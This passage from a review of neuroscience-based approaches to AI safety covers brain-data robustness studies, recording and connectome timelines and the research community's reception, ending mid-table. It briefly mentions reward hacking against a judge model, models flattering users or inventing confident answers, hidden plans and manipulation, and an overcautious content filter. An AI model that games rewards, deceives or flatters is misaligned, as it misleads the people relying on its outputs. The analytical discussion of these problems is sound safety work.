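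*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) used a similar control that bears on the dual-use worry. Researchers trained networks with recordings from monkeys. Shuffling the recordings changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 per cent, but the networks trained with unshuffled recordings resisted attacks better. In this experiment, the information specific to the brain improved safety and did little for capability, consistent with the preference in the roadmap. The study was small, with about 100 neurons from each anaesthetised monkey.

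The comparison with adversarial training, the best existing defence, is much less encouraging. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) trained networks to resemble the mouse visual cortex. These networks scored 0.0034 on the study's measure of robustness, while adversarially trained networks scored 0.029, more than eight times as much. The researchers, including Andreas Tolias, who later co-wrote the roadmap, hoped to learn why brain data helped so that engineers could build in the principle without needing the recordings.

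Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tried to find that principle. Their brain-guided networks relied more than usual on a middle range of detail that people need to recognise objects, and across the networks this reliance correlated almost perfectly with robustness (0.98). But when the researchers trained new networks to favour the same range without brain data, the networks became easier to fool. Favouring coarse shapes helped only a little. Seven years after Li and colleagues expressed their hope, nobody had a simple method that could replace the recordings.

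Similarity to the brain and resistance to attacks also do not always go together. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that ordinary networks that predict brain responses accurately are still very sensitive to small adversarial changes. That is a problem for sensory digital twins, because a twin could score well on every recording and still misidentify a slightly altered picture. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks represented pictures differently from ordinary networks, but also differently from the visual cortex of macaques. Engineers can evidently make a network robust without making it more like a brain.

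Larger comparisons have had mixed results. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 118 vision models, in which Hoak and colleagues found that models with more human-like representations tended to be more robust, but that the relationship depended on how they measured similarity.

A principle from neuroscience can help without any recordings. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, started from the observation that neurons in the cortex respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same thing, and that these variations have a pattern. They added patterned noise to one layer of a small network. If x is the layer's activity for a clean picture and x′ its activity for an altered one, the noise follows

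z ~ N(0, aC), where C is the covariance of x′ − x

and a sets its strength. The noise is largest in the directions in which alterations push the activity, so later layers learn to ignore those directions. Against one moderately strong attack on pictures of clothing, accuracy was 54 per cent with patterned noise and 26 per cent with the same amount of unpatterned noise.

More noise also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, so this method tends to trade capability for safety. But the noise helped much less against an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, which attackers calculate to find which way to change each pixel. The noise may partly hide the network's weaknesses without removing them.

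### Are humans safe?

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the human brain is an odd model for safe AI, since people wage war, favour their own family, party or race, and fall for manipulation. They point out that copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi wouldn't guarantee safety either, because an error in some physical detail or different experiences could make the copy turn out differently, as happens with identical twins.

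One proposal is to copy selected traits from the brain, such as robust perception, cooperation, and the ability to work out what other people think. This is sensible if researchers can tell which mechanisms produce the good traits, and if those mechanisms don't produce bad ones too. At present researchers mostly can't tell. Some of these traits can also be used to do harm, since con artists need to understand other people and armies depend on cooperation. A mother's attachment to her child makes her look after the child, but also makes her favour that child over a stranger's. If one circuit produces both behaviours, researchers can't copy the care without the favouritism.

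Some proposals also let an engineer be more selective than others. Someone who writes a reward function can leave aggression out of it. Someone who fine-tunes a model on brain recordings pulls it towards whatever the recordings contain, including the volunteers' prejudices. A faithful copy of a whole person includes everything. Mineault and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might one day steer such a copy, but they call this speculative. Selection is therefore hardest for the whole-brain copy, which is also meant to capture the most complete set of human values.

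Choosing which features of the brain to copy also brings back Byrnes's worry. The knowledge that lets a team leave out aggression might also let it leave out compassion, and a less careful team could get that knowledge from the same papers.

### Good eyesight and good intentions

A cruel person can recognise objects as reliably as a kind one, so human wickedness is a poor objection to copying human vision, and researchers can collect visual data from almost any volunteer with normal sight. If they want to copy human goals, however, it matters a great deal whose brain they use.

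Recognizing people more reliably makes a robot safer if it is trying to avoid them, but more dangerous if it is trying to hit them. The experiments on adversarial images measure whether a network gives the right label, not what an agent would do with the label.

Better perception could still help indirectly with a model's goals. Companies often train a model to earn high scores from a second network that judges its answers. In effect, the model searches for answers that fool the judge, much as an attacker searches for pixels that fool a classifier. A judge that is harder to fool would make reward hacking harder. But the model would still be trained to meet whatever standard the judge's makers had chosen, good or bad.

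*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* moves a little closer to behaviour by examining whether models that answer questions about pictures hold up under verbal manipulation. According to its subtitle, a closer match to early visual cortex "shields" them from it. That would be a useful kind of honesty, but a model can describe a picture accurately and still pursue something its makers never wanted. The roadmap's closest test of good intentions, fine-tuning language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, found no benefit.

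## Can neuroscience deliver in time?

The experiment on moral decisions may have failed because it used too little brain data, and brain data are slow to collect. Neuroscientists could be right about how to make AI safer but confirm it too late. The people who wrote the roadmap have called this criticism common and justified. Mineault and colleagues report that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months.

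### Counting neurons

In electrophysiology, researchers insert electrodes that pick up the electrical spikes of nearby cells. In calcium imaging, they give the cells a protein that glows when a cell is active, and film them through a microscope. Mineault and colleagues estimated both trends like this:

1. They collected about 44,000 abstracts, every neuroscience paper posted up to September 2024 on bioRxiv, a site where biologists share work before peer review.
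2. A language model picked out 513 papers that seemed to describe large recordings, then searched the full texts for the number of neurons recorded at once. One of the team checked the results by hand.
3. They added two older databases and dropped any paper that had recorded fewer neurons than ten earlier papers. That left 151.
4. For each method, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the neuron count since 1990:

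log(neurons) = a × year + b

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by a. Doubling every 5.2 years means growing by about 14 per cent a year, and doubling every 1.6 years means growing by about 54 per cent. The third step makes the line follow the laboratories with the largest recordings, so an ordinary laboratory will usually be behind it.

The roadmap's main projects have a horizon of seven years. In that time, something with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(7/T):

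| | Doubling time | Growth in seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2.5 times |
| The same, at the rate the roadmap hopes for | 2 years | 11 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 21 times |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 340 times |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 16,000 times |

The last column makes the gap look larger than it is. An AI system trained with 340 times the computing power isn't 340 times better, because each further improvement tends to require multiplying the computing power again. Mineault and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of the brain, whose predictions of neural activity improve by roughly equal steps each time the amount of data doubles. It is therefore fairer to compare the number of doublings, which is between 8 and 14 for AI computing power, about 4 for imaging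 and little more than 1 for electrodes.

The imaging trend also overstates neuroscience's progress, because it ignores the quality of the recordings. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that researchers can image a million cells but sample each one only about 20 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues, who account for both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, find that recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years.

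Even a tiny brain can be hard to record. According to Schons, the best recordings of *C. elegans* capture about half of its 302 neurons when the worm can't move and less than a third when it can. A crawling worm swings its head too fast for the tracking software to follow.

### How much time there is

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post written with help from the language model Claude, uses a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million H100s, a widely used chip, at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. At that rate, the stock would double about every ten months, which is at the slow end of the roadmap's range. AI's abilities have also advanced quickly. Since the roadmap came out, models have caught up with people on the original ARC puzzles.

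The writer expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, between about 2031 and 2036. Mineault and colleagues project that by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace and imaging will reach 10 million, about a seventh of a mouse's brain. If both forecasts are right, neuroscientists would be starting to observe a good part of a mouse's brain at work at about the time AGI arrived.

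On the slower view, they might have until the mid-2040s. Anyone who shares Sutton's doubts about language models will find that easier to believe, since the systems he wants instead still need a lot of work. Both dates are estimates, and funders have to choose projects without knowing which is more accurate.

### Faster electrodes, or fewer neurons

In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues mainly reply that progress could be faster. They believe a well-funded, coordinated effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, but they give no calculation to support this. The faster rate would make a big difference over seven years, but whole-brain recording would still be far off. Going from 5,000 neurons to all 70 million in a mouse's brain would take nearly 14 doublings, or about 28 years at the hoped-for rate and 72 at the present one.

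Laboratories have already produced much more data by working together. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea, in *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), describes how 22 laboratories agreed on common methods so that they could pool their recordings. They recorded more than 620,000 neurons across 279 brain regions in 139 mice, as the mice turned a small steering wheel to move a circle to the centre of a screen. They found activity related to the mice's decisions almost everywhere, even in regions that researchers had linked only to movement. The extra data is useful, but the electrodes still followed only hundreds of neurons at a time, so the collaboration didn't provide the speed-up that the roadmap needs.

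Recording fewer neurons may be enough, because many neurons rise and fall together and a smaller set of numbers can summarise their activity. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the worm's activity has about 30 independent patterns, a larval zebrafish's has hundreds, and a mouse's has between 10,000 and a million. The electrodes they expect in 2035 would have just enough channels for the low mouse estimate, but only a hundredth of the channels needed for the high one.

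Researchers can also reuse old recordings. In one study, a model already trained on data from eight mice needed 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to do as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. Reuse is one of the better answers to the objection because it makes each hour of recording more useful without new hardware.

### Cheaper maps

Mapping the brain's wiring has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their report, shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. Mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion at $100 each and $70 million at $1 each. A mouse's neurons are larger and more tangled than a larval zebrafish's, so the zebrafish price is only a rough guide.

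Estimates for mapping a mouse's brain have fallen just as sharply. According to Schons, a 2023 report from the medical charity Wellcome estimated that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole job would take up to 17 years. He now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough, with swollen tissue, coloured protein tags and better tracing software. In their IFP essay, Marblestone and Payne expect a cost of about $30 million, and the roadmap cites an estimate of $7 million plus $10 million for equipment, if the tags remove the need for checking. The estimates differ so much because nobody has yet mapped a mouse's brain.

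The schedules differ as well. Marblestone and Payne promise a complete male mouse connectome two years after their project starts. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* recommends a timeline of 10 to 15 years. Even Schons, who is optimistic about the new methods, allows more than twice as long as Marblestone and Payne do.

Even with cheaper maps, researchers would still need to record neural activity, because wiring alone doesn't show what the neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of larger brains to become feasible, but they expect recordings from the same brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future.

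### Help from AI

AI has made those maps much cheaper. Schons describes PATHFINDER, a Google program that can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of traced brain tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse's brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, would take more than seven million hours. That would be practical if thousands of copies could run at once with little supervision, but they can't yet. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, say that even a fruit fly's brain still takes people years to check and label, though they have since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate.

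AI can't speed up every step of brain emulation. Someone still has to preserve the tissue, slice or swell it, stain it and put it under a microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that preparing a human brain would take at least several weeks, however good the software is. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, emulating a human brain would probably take more than a year, partly because researchers would want to test the process on mice first.

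A more basic problem with this reply is that AI also speeds up AI research, so neuroscience would have to gain more from AI than AI research does to catch up. That seems unlikely while neuroscientists depend on live animals and AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. The most powerful help would also come from the systems that the safety work was supposed to be ready for.

### If the work comes too late

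Another reply is that the research would be worthwhile even if it did nothing for AI. In their IFP essay, Marblestone and Payne say that researchers increasingly see autism, schizophrenia and major depression as disorders in which the brain looks normal but its long-range wiring is slightly different. If that is right, doctors need a map of healthy wiring for comparison.

This is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but it doesn't answer the objection. An AI safety funder has to compare a mouse map with other safety work, and the medical benefits count for little in that comparison. A medical funder has to compare it with other medical research, so a project can be a decent choice for both funders without being the best choice for either.

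Schons began studying brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He hoped that copying human thought into machines would give them values closer to ours. He says he is now less certain about the safety case because AI is moving so fast, and he places more emphasis on scientific discovery and mental health. His doubt deserves some weight because he co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and remains enthusiastic about the technology.

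### Targets and results by late 2026

The roadmap's targets run to about 2031, so it is too early to call any of them missed.

| Target | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Large recordings of natural behaviour | About 2031 | 620,000 neurons in total, from mice doing a trained task |
| Virtual animals that might pass the embodied Turing test | About 2031 | A simulated worm that moves but can't learn |
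| Simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons | About 2031 | A more detailed simulation than planned, but only of a cortex at rest |
| Connectomes of five mammals | Five years from the start of funding | No complete connectome of any mammal |

The simulated cortex is the biggest success. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, from the Allen Institute, describes how American and Japanese researchers ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer for presentation at a conference in November 2025, only a year after the roadmap came out. But the roadmap's goals also included the circuits behind robust behaviour, and the simulated cortex was at rest, so it produced no behaviour. The researchers also had no full map of a mouse's brain, so they must have estimated much of the wiring.

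A simulation of a human brain shows the same weakness more clearly. Schons reports that a team at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours to compute. The team had to guess the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a single cell's width. The rapid growth of computing power therefore helps brain simulation less than one might expect, because simulators mainly lack measurements.

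The largest finished map is of a male fruit fly. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced it in October 2025, and the team published it formally in September 2026. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain say it took a ten-year partnership. The record in 2020 was 25,000 neurons, so it has doubled about every 2.2 years since then. A mouse has over 400 times as many neurons as the fly. At the same pace, researchers would finish mapping a mouse in about 2045, near the end of the slower forecast for AGI.

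That date is a rough guide, because researchers choose whole animals to map and the record moves in jumps. But it shows how far Marblestone and Payne's schedule departs from past experience. The Google team plans to finish checking a map of a larval zebrafish next, then map part of a mouse's brain.

The quality of the data has also improved. The team has released a preliminary data set with both the activity and the wiring of the same zebrafish brain, a combination that Zanichelli and colleagues had called exceptionally rare. In another fish, researchers combined a wiring map with other evidence to model how a circuit learns. Both are closer to what an AI researcher might use than a list of connections alone would be.

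### Which proposals have to wait

The objection is strongest against detailed copies of whole brains and virtual animals that must match real brain activity, since both need maps or recordings that don't exist yet. It also applies to much of the search for the brain's goals, though researchers can learn something about goals from behaviour alone.

Fine-tuning on brain data also needs new recordings, but the trend for electrodes is a poor guide to how long they will take, because the volunteers lie in ordinary scanners. The work needs more hours of their time, which a funder could buy now. Sensory digital twins also depend less on future technology than they appear to. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that ordinary recording sessions are long enough for the visual areas of mice and macaques. The main missing data are recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images, which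 a laboratory could make with its existing equipment.

Three of the eight proposals can go ahead with little or no new brain data. Better cognitive architectures would mostly use records of how people behave in games and experiments. Zador's evolutionary curriculum needs simulated animals and a lot of computing power, so it gets easier as AI advances. AI laboratories already use interpretability methods, and researchers in that field have to keep up with new models but don't need better tools for imaging the brain.

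A funder who expects AGI in the early 2030s should therefore start with interpretability and the few brain experiments possible today. The case for paying to map a mouse's brain as a safety measure depends on AGI not arriving before the 2040s, or on the new mapping methods working as quickly as their inventors hope.

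## How machine learning and alignment researchers received the proposals

AI laboratories were already using neuroscientists' methods for interpretability when the roadmap came out in November 2024, so its influence is hard to measure. A laboratory that borrows an idea from neuroscience may have got it from the roadmap, an older paper, or a colleague who used to work in neuroscience. Few people who weren't connected with the roadmap seem to have discussed its proposals in public. Researchers have continued to borrow from neuroscience, but mostly ideas that don't need new brain data.

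### What counts as a response

Researchers can respond to a proposal by arguing with it, citing it, funding it or testing it. A citation takes little effort and may be one of dozens in an introduction, but a group that spends a year testing a proposal has taken it seriously, whatever the result.

Silence is much harder to interpret. A lack of comments is a sign that a post had few readers, but it doesn't show what those readers thought. Suppose one reader in a hundred comments on a long technical post, whether or not they like it. If 100 people read the post, the chance that nobody comments is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If 500 people read it, the chance is under 1 per cent.

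Gershman and Ankit Patel criticized the earlier capability claim, arguing that engineers don't need the brain to make AI more powerful. Neither was replying to the roadmap, and Patel even recommended auditing AI with neuroscientists' methods. Someone can agree with Gershman about convolutional networks and still think that the brain's social drives are worth studying for safety.

The people who wrote the roadmap also produced the most visible follow-up work. Niccolò Zanichelli co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, and Marblestone and Payne wrote the connectome proposal. Other groups have continued to test whether brain data can make image classifiers harder to fool, but that research goes back to at least 2019, so it would probably have continued without the roadmap.

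### A summary without comments

Mineault and colleagues posted a summary of the roadmap on LessWrong in December 2024. A copy of the page from September 2025 shows no comments. Berg's 2022 post there about the NeuroAI preprint had led to a long argument with a commenter who was probably Paul Christiano.

Berg told safety researchers that they were probably too confident about how AGI would arrive, a criticism that tends to draw replies. Mineault and colleagues instead described seven lines of research, admitted that many were speculative, and invited interested researchers and funders to get in touch, so readers who weren't interested could move on without replying.

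Mineault and colleagues wrote that much of the relevant research sat in separate silos, and that AI safety research "has a different culture than AI research as a whole". Newcomers to a forum with its own culture usually have to stay and argue before people take up their ideas. In February 2026, Mineault's author page on LessWrong still listed the summary as his only post.

At least one prominent alignment researcher at an AI company gave some time to a draft of the roadmap in private. Mineault and colleagues thank Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, among its reviewers. The acknowledgement doesn't show which parts he read, what he thought of them, or whether Anthropic adopted any of the proposals, and authors often thank people who disagreed with them.

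### Neuroscience in the annual reviews

Annual reviews on LessWrong list what alignment researchers are working on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* appeared about a month after the roadmap, which was too soon to expect much effect. It does include the group of Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London who studies how simple networks learn. It describes the group as studying learning for the sake of biology, and then "someone else uses this work to do something safety related".

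That would be a fair description of several proposals in the roadmap, and it helps explain who pays for such work. Saxe's listed funders are scientific ones, such as the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, while several interpretability projects in the same review received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research. The roadmap's publisher, the Amaranth Foundation, also funds science.

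Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* is better evidence, because alignment researchers had by then had a year to react. Its writers went through the year's alignment preprints, the posts on the Alignment Forum, and a lot of Twitter. Two of their headings are about brains:

- "Brainlike-AGI Safety" covers attempts to find the circuits behind people's social and moral instincts and work out what they do. It has six listed outputs.
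- "Human inductive biases" covers attempts to find a theory of learning that applies to both people and AI systems. It also has six.

Together they account for 12 of about 800 links in the review, or 1.5 per cent. Most alignment agendas are also small. Debate, a well-known proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, also has six listed outputs, and "Guaranteed-Safe AI" has five, while attacks on current models have 57. The reviewers evidently regard brain-based safety as a real but minor line of research. They have no separate heading for digital twins, copied brains, fine-tuning on brain data or an evolutionary curriculum.

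One reader responded to the review's line about changing training to reflect "actual human reward". The reader pointed out that most biological needs have a healthy range, where too much is as bad as too little, so an AI that maximises something without limit is unlike an animal from the start. Mineault and colleagues had made much the same point in the roadmap, about an AI whose drive to make paper clips could be satisfied. But the reader linked to a different post on the subject, so the reader and Mineault's group seem to have reached the idea separately.

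The counts are rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and listed only some of the outputs. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, complained that the entry on its work gave invented titles to real links. The same entry cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that doesn't seem to exist, so a count of an idea's critics could be wrong unless the links are checked first.

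AE Studio already favored neurotechnology and knew how to build it, yet it found the timing objection strong enough to change its plans. *The Neglected Approaches Approach* explains that the company first planned to spend its consulting profits on brain-computer interfaces, to make people more capable and so better at solving problems such as alignment. When the company came to expect advanced AI sooner, it moved more of its effort to alignment itself, hoping that its background in neuroscience would still be useful. It made this decision before Mineault and colleagues published their roadmap, so it wasn't responding to them.

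### Byrnes and his readers

Steven Byrnes has probably done more with neuroscience than any other alignment researcher. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he looks back on a theory he had just published of how the brain might produce drives such as compassion and the urge to follow norms. He considered it huge progress after years of work, then "sensed diminishing returns on puzzling over neuroscience" and decided to apply what he knew to alignment directly.

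Byrnes, the alignment researcher who knew the most about the brain, had decided that more neuroscience wasn't the best use of his time. This could weaken the case for the roadmap, but it is a better argument against more theorising than against more data. Byrnes works mainly from other people's published results and may have got most of what he could out of them. A detailed map of the hypothalamus, of the kind he had argued for in 2023, would give him new evidence to work from.

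Byrnes still starts from human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that if humans can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds. But he has no program that would give an AGI good motives towards people, and he calls writing one an unsolved problem.

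The argument depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". One LessWrong commenter objected that people who behave well do so among others of roughly equal power, who can punish them, leave them or vote them out, while an AGI might have few equals. The commenter had co-written an article that treated brain-like AGI in much the same way, but no longer thought this was enough to align one. The commenter considered human social instincts hard to reverse-engineer, and called Byrnes's attempt to do so "extensive and lonely". The commenter also argued that humans aren't reliably kind outside the societies that keep them in check, giving genocide and slavery as examples and attributing them to a mixture of psychopathy and false beliefs.

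Another, much more hopeful reader argued that copying the brain's motives might also be the shortest route to alignment, since the researchers of the 1980s who tried to copy the brain with neural networks had eventually done better than those who relied on logic. This brings the old dispute about capabilities into the case for safety. If Gershman is right that those researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, their success is weak evidence that a close copy of its motivational circuits would work.

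Byrnes's ideas have received more visible attention than the roadmap. The Future of Life Institute released its interview with him on 4 April 2025, the day after Mineault and colleagues posted their revised roadmap. The episode's description lists a comparison of AI safety strategies among its topics but doesn't mention the roadmap. Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap, later devoted much of his Asterisk essay to Byrnes's theory. Byrnes may have received more attention partly because he offers a single theory that a listener can follow in an hour, while the roadmap contains eight proposals in about 100 pages.

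### Borrowing without the roadmap

Sparse coding is the most popular idea with a neuroscience connection. The 2025 review lists 44 outputs under that heading, more than under any other in interpretability. Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which resemble neuroscientists' older models of the visual cortex. The 2024 review estimates that 10 to 50 people were already working on the method full-time, so its popularity can't be attributed to the roadmap.

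This is a kind of acceptance, but it didn't require researchers to believe anything about the brain. A sparse autoencoder is useful if it helps someone find the feature that makes a model flatter its users, and it would work as well if neuroscientists discovered that the visual cortex doesn't use sparse codes.

AI researchers have also borrowed global workspace theory, an account of how the mind is organised. A July 2026 paper in Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's researchers publish interpretability work online, used it to study language models. The theory began in psychology, and neuroscientists developed it further. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and most information stays within one process unless it enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. For example, a driver may change gear without thinking about it, but a child stepping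 into the road affects what the driver sees, says and does next.

Researchers can apply this theory to a language model by looking for information that many parts of the network use at the same time. If a model had something like a workspace, it would be a good place for an auditor to look for a hidden plan. But the resemblance might be superficial, because language models pass information between their layers in a way that brains don't. Researchers can test the idea by changing the supposed workspace and seeing what the model does, which is far easier than doing the same to a person.

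None of the roadmap's eight proposals depends on global workspace theory, but the paper fits the general plan of using neuroscience for interpretability. It is also close to what Summerfield recommended in his debate with Gershman, since the researchers used neuroscience to explain a machine that engineers had already built and didn't need a better brain scanner to do so.

### Machine learning researchers

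In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) write that "most AI researchers in industry and academia do not care about neuroscience" and that the big companies prefer to invest in current methods. They also admit that NeuroAI has too few success stories, or too few that people know about.

This remark comes from a list of weaknesses drawn up at a workshop for people who want more neuroscience in AI, not from a survey. Researchers who feel ignored are not the best judges of why. The workshop's participants were also thinking of NeuroAI in general, which is mostly about capabilities. A machine learning researcher who doesn't care whether brains can improve robots might still care whether brain recordings can make a model more honest. But the remark fits the shortage of published replies to the roadmap, since researchers who don't follow neuroscience are unlikely to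 read 100 pages about it or write a rebuttal.

One of the few outside discussions of the roadmap is in RealKM (2026), a magazine about knowledge management. It summarises the case for brain-inspired safety without criticising it, and calls the paper new 16 months after Mineault and colleagues posted it. It also changes their main claim slightly, replacing humans as the model for safe AI with "human knowledge", perhaps with its readers in mind. The difference matters because language models already have a great deal of human knowledge, and Mineault and colleagues still think they need something from the brain.

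Other researchers have made a similar case for safety. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes giving current AI a way to learn from the consequences of actions, knowledge built from reusable parts, and a memory for particular events. The full title presents these as a route to "Safe, Interpretable and Human-Like AI". The paper argues that today's systems lack a sense of agency and responsibility, and that people can't easily see how they reach a decision.

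A household robot that remembers events, understands causes and recombines what it knows might remember that it broke a vase last week, work out which movement did it, and take another route. That would make it safer, but the same abilities would also make it far more capable, including at things its owner never wanted. The paper is good evidence that the safety argument had spread beyond the people who wrote the roadmap by late 2025, but much weaker evidence that the argument had changed what researchers wanted to build, because animals' ability to learn from their own actions and remember events had been part of the case for capabilities since 2017.

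### What neuroscientists did with the safety argument

Neuroscientists are a useful comparison because they have the most to gain from the proposals. The US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative held a NeuroAI workshop on 12 and 13 November 2024, two weeks before the roadmap came out. The workshop shows what the field cared about at the time.

According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024), 193 people attended the workshop in person and 1,749 online, from 48 countries. They discussed energy-efficient chips, virtual brains, medical devices, and insects as models for machines that make their own decisions. The organisers hoped for "safer, more secure, and efficient computing technologies for health", and wanted ethical rules to protect people's privacy, agency and identity. Neither aim concerns whether an AI system pursues what people intend.

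Some of the research was still relevant to alignment. Aditya Nair of Caltech won the poster competition for using machine learning to discover how the brain produces aggression, a drive that Mineault and colleagues want engineers to leave out of AI. An alignment researcher might have asked him whether anyone could remove aggression and keep the rest. The organisers mention his work only as a contribution to neuroscience.

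The National Science Foundation (NSF) held its own workshop in August 2025, nine months after the roadmap. Zador, who wrote the roadmap's evolutionary curriculum, took part. This time alignment came up, and Fellous and colleagues' workshop report put it first in a list of unsolved problems where neuroscience could help, ahead of energy, computing power and data.

The workshop's participants used "alignment" somewhat differently from alignment researchers. The language group asked whether research on people's biases could improve alignment, and gave the example of "pathological altruism", where someone causes harm by trying to help. An AI company might similarly make its content filter so cautious that it produces absurd results. Yiannis Aloimonos, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted alignment in the sense of robots and people understanding words in similar ways. He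 proposed linking every verb to the movements and sensations that go with it. A robot with that ability would better understand what "pour" means, but it could still act in ways that harm people.

The students and postdocs at the workshop were more interested in safety than the general list of weaknesses would suggest. Their own list included poor education in ethics and safety, and little foresight about the risks of new technology. They also wanted employers and grant reviewers to consider work on safety. Otherwise, a young neuroscientist who spends two years on alignment may have nothing to show a hiring committee.

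A later paper from the same workshop has almost the same title but different priorities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, May 2026) organises its case around three gaps: AI can't deal with the physical world, learns in a limited and brittle way, and uses too much energy and data. The earlier list of unsolved problems also included energy and data, but it had alignment at the top, and alignment isn't one of the three gaps.

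In their updated energy argument, Zador and colleagues put the electricity for training a leading language model at about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for some 285,000 years. That is about 50 times as long as the manifesto's figure for GPT-3. The comparison still leaves out the energy used by evolution.

Gershman had criticised the manifesto's account of where reinforcement learning came from. In the 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues also make a small concession on this history, saying that Sutton and Barto had "independently formalized" the signal that dopamine neurons carry. But they still open by claiming that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience".

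### A robot with reflexes

Some of the 2026 paper is safety work, though it isn't described that way. Zador and colleagues complain that language models lack awareness of the gaps in their knowledge. A person who has never done any plumbing knows that they haven't, while a model may invent a confident answer. Zador and colleagues present this as a limit on learning, whereas Mineault and colleagues had treated it as a safety problem, under robustness.

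The most concrete safety idea is to build robots in layers, like those that evolved in the nervous system. A spinal reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove before the cortex can respond, which leaves the cortex free to plan. Zador and colleagues want a robot's lower layers to follow simple rules that engineers can prove safe, while its higher layers learn from experience.

A speed limit shows how this could work. Suppose the robot can slow down by a metres per second every second, and the nearest person is d metres away. To stop in time, it must travel no faster than √(2ad). The lower layer can enforce that limit whatever the higher layer wants:

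actual speed = min(requested speed, √(2ad))

With a = 2, the limit is 2 metres per second when a person is 1 metre away and 1 metre per second when they are a quarter of a metre away. Whatever the higher layer learns about kitchens, the robot will still stop before it hits someone who is standing still, provided its sensors and brakes work.

This is a good idea, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the higher layer. But it protects people only from dangers that an engineer can write down as a simple rule. The robot could obey the speed limit and still carry the wrong medicine to a patient, and a speed limit can't stop a chatbot from lying. Alignment researchers worry mostly about cases like these.

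Zador and colleagues' timetable has the same emphasis. They want robots to have protective reflexes within five years and to recognise the ethical features of their own actions in 10 to 20 years. On the faster forecasts, AGI would arrive before that second goal is met. In a short passage on ethics, they warn that AI designed to model emotions could manipulate people, and that regulators will struggle to certify a machine that keeps learning. They say these questions need attention now, but don't include them in the research plan's three main problems.

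### Who wants a mouse connectome

Marblestone and Payne's proposal has had even fewer public replies than the roadmap. The best challenge came from Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview where Marblestone conceded that a connectome alone mostly wouldn't reveal how the brain learns. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expressed support for connectomics, but he did so two years before the proposal.

Neuroscientists like the idea of mapping a mouse's brain. Zador and colleagues expect a simplified electronic copy of one to be feasible within five years, a monkey's in ten, and a human's in twenty. They want to use these copies to test theories of learning and movement, design efficient chips, and eventually treat diseases such as Parkinson's. They don't mention copying a mammal's social rewards to make AI kinder.

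Fellous and colleagues report that researchers ran a model of the fruit fly's connectome on Loihi 2, an Intel chip that imitates spiking neurons. They discuss it as a test of whether such chips have enough memory for a large, irregular network. So a finished brain map was used to test computing hardware, but nobody at the workshop seems to have proposed using it to derive a reward function.

This is a problem for the safety case, though not for the map itself. If neuroscientists map the mouse connectome for other reasons, alignment researchers can still use it. But they would have to do the later steps themselves, from finding the circuit to training an agent with it, and very few of them now work on anything like this.

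### Reception by audience

| Audience | Accepted | Disputed | Mostly ignored | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
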